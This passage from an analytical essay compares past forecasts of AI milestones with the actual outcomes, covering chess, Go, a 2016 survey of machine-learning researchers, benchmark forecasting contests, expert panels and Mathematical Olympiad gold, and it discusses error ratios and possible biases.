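
All but one of these forecasts concern the same event, so they are closer to one case than to five. The ratio also tends to fall as the event approaches, partly because of arithmetic. In 1993 the actual wait was four years, so only a forecast of less than four years could have been too early. People who always answer "ten or twenty years" will produce this pattern whatever they know about chess, and Alexander suspects AI researchers of a similar habit.

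A forecast could also depend on whether the question was about a single game or a match. One participant in the 1993 discussion guessed that a computer would beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in a match in 1997.

### Go

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Forecasters who looked at the question in the weeks before the match mostly expected AlphaGo to win. People often cite the win as an AI milestone that came early, which is true relative to some long-range guesses.

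Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that a computer win might be ten years away. In a book published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that amateur programs were gaining about one rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Both forecasts have an error ratio of about 0.2.

Other specialists gave earlier dates. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage reports that about a year before the match he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and projected that programs would pass the top human level in four years. It took five, a ratio of actual to forecast time of 1.25. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and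 suspected that the claim that "experts" expected another decade relied on cherry-picked quotations.

The ratios depend a little on which match counts as AI reaching top human performance. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That date changes Yamashita's ratio to 1.5 and Coulom's to about 0.3, so each stays on the same side of 1 as before.

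Short-range forecasts changed quickly with the news. On the Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), by the user Adrian, the crowd gave about 30 percent before DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, and 90 percent afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The question covered only one year, so the 30 percent was a smaller miss than it seems. If the chance stays at 30 percent a year, the chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is 0.7^*t*, which falls to one half after about 1.9 years. A forecaster who said 30 percent could therefore have expected the milestone within about two years, much sooner than Coulom's ten.

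According to secondhand reports, on the day before the first game the crowd on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning the match against Lee, and the Metaculus crowd gave it 64 percent. Good Judgment Open's record of the question, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol …?* (2016), shows that 571 people took part. It gives a final forecast of 98 percent, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had already won two games.

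The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has recalled a figure of about 20 percent from superforecasters, generalist forecasters selected for their strong records. The crowd figures don't show whether he is right, because anyone could join either site. Individual forecasters differed, and one commenter on Good Judgment Open put the chance of Lee winning all five games at 65 to 75 percent.

Go players were more surprised than the crowds. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll on a Go forum, 23 of 113 voters picked AlphaGo. This vote share is not a probability, but it is consistent with Lynn's account, written during the match, that the top professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory. They could judge how well AlphaGo played in October from its games that month, but they knew less about how much DeepMind could improve it in five months.

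After AlphaGo won the first two games, forecasters moved too far in its favor. On Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, they gave Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one, but he won the fourth.

When a crowd gives the favourite a 65 percent chance of winning, the favourite should lose about one time in three. One win for the favourite can't show that the crowd was biased in either direction, so the claim that AI won at Go earlier than expected rests on a few long-range guesses and the expectations of Go players.

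### How far AlphaGo departed from the trend

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee, Brundage argued that the program was a smaller jump than it appeared. Its lead over earlier Go programs in DeepMind's comparison came from both better methods and much more hardware, and he tried to separate the two effects.

Go programs, like chess players, have Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings gives the share of points the stronger side should score:

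expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91 percent, and a player rated 800 points above has one of 99 percent. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and the added hardware alone raised its rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional level.

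The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor. Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than Zen's latest release. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although one from Facebook used up to 64 graphics processors.

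DeepMind also put in more effort, with 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including experts on Go programs, compared with one or two at Facebook. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games, though Brundage hadn't checked what data its rivals used. Progress in computer Go was already speeding up before AlphaGo appeared. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and Zen's latest release had briefly reached a high rank on an online Go server, reportedly because it now used neural networks.

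Brundage accepted that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but he thought it unclear whether it was still ahead after allowing for the extra people, data and hardware. He also used DeepMind's hardware tests to forecast the match against Lee. Extrapolating the results to the match's longer thinking time gave AlphaGo a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, and he concluded that it had a very good chance of winning.

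This explains well why Coulom and Bostrom were wrong, but their forecasts still count as errors, because anyone who names a date has to forecast how much a company will spend as well as what the spending will achieve. At a gathering about a year earlier, game AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They couldn't know when that effort would come or which game it would target.

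### The 2016 survey

The forecasts of chess and Go come from people who happened to volunteer them. In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators instead surveyed researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. The non-respondents were similar to the respondents in seniority, citations and country of origin, which makes a large non-response bias less likely, though Grace and colleagues couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured.

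The survey covered 32 tasks, and each researcher was asked about four chosen at random. Some gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, while others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task again counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would try. Only 24 people answered about StarCraft. If the two versions of the question were split evenly, the usual StarCraft figure comes from about a dozen people.

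AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording of the tasks, which is often stricter than their short labels. The Go task, for instance, was to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as Lee Sedol had played in his life.

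The table shows the seven game-playing tasks. The median comes from people who answered in years. For the pooled forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves across both versions of the question. The last column shows the actual wait divided by the median, using 6.5 years as a minimum wait where Levermore judged that no system had done the task by February 2023.

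| Task | Median (years) | Pooled forecast (years) | Done by February 2023? | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | Yes, in 2019 | about 1.0 |
| Angry Birds, better than the best players | 4 | 3 | No | above 1.6 |
| StarCraft 2, against the best players | 5 | 6 | No | above 1.3 |
| Half of Atari games, after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | 6.6 | No | above 1.3 |
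| Go, with a human amount of practice | 8.5 | 17.6 | No | above 0.8 |
| All Atari games, against professional testers | 10 | 8.8 | No | above 0.65 |
| A random computer game, after 10 minutes' play | 10 | 12.4 | No | above 0.65 |

Four of these median dates had passed by Levermore's cutoff. AI had done the poker task by then but not the other three, which were therefore late. Levermore allowed a year between feasibility and a public result, which lowers the StarCraft and 20-minute Atari figures from 1.3 to 1.1. The median dates in the last three rows had not yet arrived.

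Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by his cutoff, and he judged that ten had been. The results differed greatly between kinds of task. Linear interpolation between each task's 10, 50 and 90 percent points gives its probability of being done by 5.5 years, and adding up these probabilities within each group gives the number of tasks expected in that group.

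| Kind of task | Number | Expected | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 22 | 5.1 | 9 |

This is the pattern behind Levermore's remark about slow progress in games and robotics. The robotics tasks were folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a race. "Everything else" includes writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions, both of which had medians of ten years and were done in about half that time. (It also includes the Putnam mathematics contest, which the researchers put 35 years away.)

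The Brier score doesn't show this difference because it ignores the direction of a miss. Applying Levermore's rule for assigning probabilities row by row gives Brier scores of 0.11 for the games and 0.24 for the other tasks, so by this measure the researchers did better on games. Six non-game tasks account for about 70 percent of the total penalty, because AI did all six after the rule had given each only a 10 percent chance. A game milestone that was late added less to the penalty because the researchers had given it a 50 percent chance.

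The researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would do first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 were much worse at predicting the order. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI did the tasks.

The 2022 group's median dates for the seven game tasks were later than the 2016 group's by a median of six years, compared with three years for the whole list. Six years had passed between the two sets of forecasts, so the typical expected wait for a game task had not shrunk. Both groups expected AI to master Angry Birds before almost any other task.

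### Which results count

Alexander scored the survey separately and agreed with Levermore on all seven games, but some verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task.

Poker is the easiest case. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a former World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em. Pluribus never entered the World Series, but the task was only to play well enough to win it, and all three judges Alexander cites accepted the result.

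The StarCraft forecast is harder to score. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with a rating above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The survey task was to beat the best players at least half the time, working from a video of the screen. AlphaStar got its information about the units from the game's software and hadn't shown that it could beat the best players that often. If Grandmaster level is accepted, the milestone came early, with an error ratio of about 0.7. Under the survey's exact terms, it was still unmet several years later. *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019), by the Metaculus user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, closed on 30 November 2023 without a qualifying win, which puts the ratio above 1.5.

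A similar problem affects the Atari games. DeepMind reported in 2020 that its Agent57 program had scored above a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard test set. But Levermore and Alexander both marked the task as not done, and the standard set does leave out many Atari games. If Agent57 counts, the milestone took about four years instead of the forecast ten.

Whether games came late in the survey depends largely on these two verdicts. If the researchers' probabilities were right and the seven results were independent, the chance of at most one success would be about 4 percent, so a count of one would be decent evidence that the researchers expected too much. Counting Agent57 makes two successes, and the chance of two or fewer is about 22 percent. Counting AlphaStar as well makes three, close to the 3.3 expected.

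Forecasts of when a milestone will be "feasible" are hard to score even when everyone agrees on the result. No program had beaten the best Angry Birds players by early 2023, and Metaculus still listed that milestone as an open question after December 2023, which puts the ratio at about 1.9 or more. But the researchers were forecasting what a leading laboratory *could* do, and a game that no leading laboratory seriously attempts can stay unbeaten for years after beating it becomes feasible. Levermore could only score what companies had made public, so his method tends to make neglected games look late.

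Both scorings stop in 2023, and the median dates for the remaining game forecasts have since passed. The date for Go with a human amount of practice was the end of 2024, and the dates for the full Atari set and the random computer game were in mid-2026. Any of these that AI achieved after the scorings but before its median date would count as early. For the games that were already late, the ratio keeps growing until AI wins. By December 2026 it would be 2.6 for Angry Birds, if that is still unbeaten, and 2.1 for StarCraft on the strict reading.

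### Which way the errors lean

Counting events instead of forecasts leaves about nine cases, several without a clear verdict. A program beat Levy later than McCarthy forecast. A program beat the world chess champion later than forecasters expected in the 1950s, but mostly earlier than those of the 1980s and 1990s expected. Success at Go came earlier than Coulom and Bostrom forecast and slightly later than Yamashita forecast. Poker was on time. Angry Birds and 20-minute Atari were late, while StarCraft and the full Atari set could be judged either way.

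That is too few cases to establish a bias, and they aren't independent, since the Go, StarCraft and Atari results all came from DeepMind. But it is enough to reject the simple claim that milestones with clear rules will come early. If anything, the survey suggests they come late, and it is the only part of the record in which someone chose the games before knowing the outcomes.

The survey's selection of games was also unusual. AI Impacts wanted tasks that no AI system had yet done, and by 2016 this often required adding a restriction to a game that computers already played well. Four of the seven tasks limited how much a system could practise or ruled out knowledge specific to the game. Late results on those tasks may show that researchers expected AI to learn quickly sooner than it did, an error that has little to do with whether a game has a score.

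The effort laboratories put into a game explains more of the pattern than scoring does. Go attracted a large team and a great deal of hardware, and programs beat the top players years before Coulom expected. Angry Birds also has rules, a score and a regular AI competition, but it offered a leading laboratory much less prestige. However, this explanation is easy to fit after the event, and nobody in 2016 published a forecast of which games the laboratories would take up. To use it, a forecaster would have to predict where companies will spend their money and how much progress that spending will produce.

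## Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021

Forecasters had only a handful of wins and losses to predict in games, and people still dispute several of them. Benchmarks provide a fuller record, because researchers publish new scores every few months and forecasters can predict the best score any system will reach by a given date. Most scores forecast this way since 2021 turned out higher than predicted. The largest errors were on tests of language models, and the score on at least one image recognition test was lower than predicted.

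A high outcome percentile means that progress came early when the forecast is of a score, but late when it is of a waiting time. If a score falls at a forecaster's 95th percentile, the forecaster gave only a 5% chance of a higher one.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later dates.

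| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognize actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

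The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. Of the other two results, one was somewhat higher than forecast and the other somewhat lower.

The MATH error is also large when measured in time. The best score was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and the contestants expected it to pass 50 percent only around 2025. It did so in less than a year, an error ratio of about 0.2. Steinhardt had thought the contestants' forecast was too optimistic. Most people would score below 50 percent on MATH, and when his group released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for the models of the time.

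The 2022 score depended on when Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which happened to be the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high rather than too low. The error ratio would have stayed almost the same, because the 50 percent milestone would still have come about three years ahead of the forecast. When scores move in jumps, the gap between the forecast and the score on a fixed day can be misleading, so it helps to check the date of the milestone as well.

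Hypermind's software caused part of the error by capping how wide a distribution contestants could enter on some questions, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that the cap had kept the MMLU result outside his 90 percent interval. He didn't blame the cap for the MATH result, because he hadn't reached it on that question and was about 90 percent sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

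Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. This forecast had no such cap, and Minerva's 2022 score was already around its 75th percentile.

A better reference class might have helped the contestants. One reader of the results suggested looking at how fast scores rise after researchers introduce a benchmark, citing LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year. One case isn't a reference class, but from a set of them the contestants would have learned that very low scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly. They also had reason to forecast a wider range because few people had yet tried to raise the score on MATH.

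All four benchmarks had fixed rules and a published score, so having a score can't by itself explain why results on MATH and MMLU exceeded the forecasts by so much. Both test language models, which improved rapidly that year. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether an image classifier can handle deliberately altered images, and language models contributed little to that.

### The same questions in later years

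In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast (at his 41st percentile), and the MMLU result was slightly above his median (at his 66th). The crowd on Metaculus made very similar forecasts, which Steinhardt judged slightly better than his own.

He had reached his MATH forecast partly by listing ways models might improve and estimating how many points each would add. Models could, for instance, be larger, train on more mathematics, or get better at writing out their reasoning step by step. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Most of the improvements on his list had happened. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data of every kind, and that a new record-holder can lack an advantage the old one had. OpenAI's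 extra training used about 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematics, while Google had used 26 billion for Minerva.

The rules also affected the result. OpenAI's researchers had a method for choosing among a model's answers that added about ten points, which would probably have put the result above Steinhardt's median, but they had trained it on data the contest did not allow. In August 2023, other researchers reported 84.3 percent for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. That didn't count either, because the questions assumed no calculator, and a short program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

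Hypermind's forecasters also made a second round of forecasts, which closed a month after Steinhardt published his. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned in July 2022 that their MMLU median of 72.5 percent looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74 percent. A participant later wondered whether some of the forecasts were out of date.

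The same participant said he stayed out of the MMLU question in another tournament because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, which copied Hypermind's rules, counted scores from unreleased models as long as the company reported them. Outsiders were therefore forecasting both what laboratories would achieve and what they had already achieved but not yet announced.

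The last of the four dates passed in June 2025. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025 and still had no official answer that October, but a similar question gives a good idea of the outcome. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result before 2025, which was 94.8 percent. The original Hypermind forecast of a little over half by June 2025 was therefore too low by about 40 points.

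The final crowd forecast on that question was much more accurate, with a Metaculus median of 95 percent and half of the probability between 92.9 and 97.1 percent. But forecasters could update until the question closed on 1 January 2025, by which time MATH was close to saturation and the leading scores were public. The accuracy of the final forecast is therefore little evidence of what the same people expected in 2021.

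### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks, and Hypermind's users are not necessarily the best forecasters available. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, despite the incentives and months of discussion.

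Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
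| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average of the three | 30.0% | 12.2% |

All three scores were higher than the participants had anticipated, and the outcome of a question about the Mathematical Olympiad surprised both groups even more. How bad the misses were depends on what these probabilities measure. If they are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the QuALITY result would be at about the experts' 57th percentile, so not much of a surprise, and the MATH and MMLU results would be at about their 79th and 75th. All three results would be between the superforecasters' 80th and 93rd percentiles.

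Some superforecasters had started from out-of-date information. In the first stage, around July 2022 for most participants, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55 percent, although Minerva had just scored 50.3 percent. The AI experts didn't make this mistake, perhaps because they had heard of Minerva in time. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress, but the group's final forecasts were still too low.

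The tournament also included questions unrelated to AI, and participants overestimated progress on some of them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

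These targets have clear definitions and published results, as benchmarks do, so the climate results suggest that having a measurable target doesn't by itself make people underestimate progress. But lowering the price of hydrogen requires factories, while a benchmark score can jump when one company releases a model. People might still underestimate progress on benchmarks because software is easy to optimize against a test.

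The results on climate technology also make the experts' lead on AI look less like superior insight. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it showed no advantage over the trend rule.

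This result covers all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore isn't evidence that a simple rule works for benchmarks. On MATH in 2022, a forecaster who assumed no change from 6.9 percent would have missed by 43 points, compared with 38 for Hypermind.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

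The same institute has surveyed one panel monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts and about 60 superforecasters. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public. For most quantities, panelists give a median and 25th and 75th percentiles, so the results show how unsure each person is as well as how much they disagree.

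Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later problem sets could be harder, but the question will resolve at 33 percent or more.

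A reader of the institute's post pointed out, however, that the set had only 15 problems, so the median expert was forecasting about two correct answers in 2026 and five in 2030. When the survey went out, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. Luck can account for some of that. A system with an independent 20 percent chance on each of 15 problems will solve five or more about one time in six, and a lucky result is more likely to count because the question uses the best system's score.

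The experts' forecast was still much too low, since AI almost immediately reached a score they had expected to take five years. But the difference between 14 and 33 percent is only three problems.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, instead of half. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

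The record had therefore passed the public's figure after 18 of the 255 days, an error ratio of about 0.07. It had doubled in a single update, but could grow by only about 10 percent more in the rest of the year if the experts' median was to be right. Forecasts for a longer horizon of eight hours differed much more. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

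Panelists disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Across the panel's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030. Some people on the panel may therefore have predicted the pace of progress about correctly, and the institute plans to identify the most accurate ones and see what they think about other questions.

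### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems in four tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. Many of the problems would take a researcher hours or days. In 2025 the median expert on the panel forecast a score of 75 percent on the first three tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more, which Murphy and colleagues count as saturation.

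Short-range forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 40 percent for the end of that year, within a percentage point of the result, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

The next year, a forecast for Tier 4 was much further off. In May 2026, prices in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market with 33 traders, implied a median of about 68 percent for the best score by the end of the year and a 4 percent chance of a score of 90 percent or more. In September, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent.

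In the meantime, on 12 June, Epoch AI had released a major update to the test that, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems across FrontierMath. A correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so a trader in May had some reason to think that no system could reach 90 percent, however good it was, though the market's rules allowed for an updated version of similar difficulty. Part of the forecasting error may therefore come from not foreseeing the corrections, and nobody has separated that part from the failure to foresee better models.

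A system that solves nearly all the Tier 4 problems, which are the hardest, has very probably also passed the 75 percent that the experts forecast for the easier tiers. If so, a milestone that they expected around 2030 took little more than a year, which gives an error ratio of about a quarter or less.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, six of which remain unsolved. He said he didn't know whether progress on mathematical benchmarks was a useful reference class. Tier 4 seemed to him closer to the prize problems than Olympiad questions did, but he said the prize problems require deep thought over very long periods. He gave a 40 percent chance by 2030, about twice the panel's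 median, and said that a public statement by the head of Google DeepMind influenced his forecast most.

### How much forecasters learned

The clearest sign of learning by forecasters comes from the first two years of MATH and MMLU forecasts. Hypermind's first forecasts and Steinhardt's both covered a little less than a year, so a shorter forecasting period doesn't explain his better results in 2023. He had seen the 2022 errors and listed specific ways models could improve. But MATH was also easier to forecast by then, because scores had risen from near the bottom of the range to about the middle. Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same errors and were again far off on MMLU.

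Forecasters who knew about past errors still couldn't tell from them how large a correction to make. In 2021 the contestants expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 points in the first year, and they rose by 43.4, more than seven times as much. Someone who expected a further gain of 20 points in the second year and multiplied it by seven to correct for that error would have forecast a score well above 100 percent, but the actual gain was 19 points.

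Forecasters also seem to have applied little of what they learned from one benchmark to the next. The institute had already published the tournament's underestimates of AI progress when the panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025, but the median expert still expected the score to rise slowly from about 7 percent. MATH stood at about the same score when people forecast it, and both forecasts missed by a wide margin. This fits the S-curve explanation and suggests assigning much more probability to high scores on any new benchmark that models mostly fail.

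Censoring affects the recent results, because before a question's deadline the best score so far can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. The LiveCodeBench Pro, time-horizon and Tier 4 questions all run to the end of 2026 or later, and they stand out now because scores passed the forecasts early.

Hypermind's 2022 round and the tournament avoid this problem, since their deadlines have passed whatever the outcome. Together they cover five different benchmarks, and scores were above the forecast on four and below it on one. If each direction were equally likely, four or more of the five would be above the forecast about 19 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a bias. The sizes of the misses are stronger evidence, because scores exceeded the forecast by 38 points on MATH and 10 on MMLU, but fell short by less than 4 points on the one benchmark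 where they were lower. However, the MATH and MMLU misses aren't independent, because both benchmarks test language models, and a forecaster who underestimated how fast those models were improving would have been wrong about both.

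## Forecasts of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a threshold event, and the contest takes place only once a year, so forecasters have less to extrapolate from than with a benchmark score. AI systems first scored high enough for gold in July 2025, years before the median dates from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Most of that error came from underestimating AI, but luck with the problems and the medal cutoff also contributed.

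### The contest and the rules for an AI entrant

Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. The IMO gives medals to about half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Graders look for a rigorous proof, and a correct answer without one earns at most one point, as Greg Burnham explained in a preview of the 2025 contest for Epoch AI (2025).

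Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" because the gold cutoff depends on how well the human contestants do, and because problems that are hard for people are not always hard for AI systems. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five. If a year's problems are hard for people but easier for AI systems, an AI system needs fewer points for gold and can earn them more easily.

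Researchers had to invent the rules for an AI entrant, and they disagreed. The IMO Grand Challenge, a committee's preliminary proposal, would give the system each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and require a Lean proof in return. The system would have the same time as a human contestant, with no partial credit or internet access, and its developers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. In a discussion in the Lean community (2023), Joseph Myers argued that rules of this kind keep entrants from cheating or overstating their results. A system finished before the contest can't have learned from a published solution, and outsiders can check its marks without the IMO's private marking schemes.

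The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund launched in November 2023, instead requires systems to read the problems as contestants do and write proofs that people can follow. Entrants must also share their work publicly. A forecast of "gold" could therefore refer to several different events, some of which had not happened when newspapers reported that AI had won gold.

### The long-range forecasts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who attended the 2008 Olympiad, debated the question with Yudkowsky in November 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that a system would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests.

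He had first guessed that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. Within a week he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs, and he later blamed the first guess on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He had almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

The bet shows how little one threshold event can reveal about who forecasts better. Gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's:

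16% ÷ 8% = 2

The absence of gold would have favoured Christiano only slightly:

92% ÷ 84% ≈ 1.1

Christiano agreed that a strict scoring rule would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own if AI won gold. He didn't think readers had to follow that rule, because neither of them had thought about the question for more than a few hours. But he said gold would be significant evidence about AI in general, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent.

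Like Christiano, the participants in the 2022 tournament did not expect gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave an 8.6 percent probability to gold by July 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. These figures are also the percentiles at which the actual date fell in each group's forecast. The reported median dates were about 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters.

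Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Gold came 2.7 years later. If the medians refer to the start of each year, the forecast waits were 7.2 and 12.2 years:

experts: 2.7 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 0.4

superforecasters: 2.7 ÷ 12.2 ≈ 0.2

Both groups expected gold much later than it happened. The superforecasters' ratio is about the same as that for Hypermind's forecast of 50 percent on MATH. The two errors aren't independent, since both come from underestimating language models.

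### Markets before the 2025 contest

A reader of Christiano's post set up a Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early on, one trader pushed the price down from 58 percent to 40, which was still far above the probability either Christiano or Yudkowsky had given. The price is only weak evidence that the crowd knew better than they did, because the trader thought 40 percent was still too high but didn't want to tie up play money for years to correct it.

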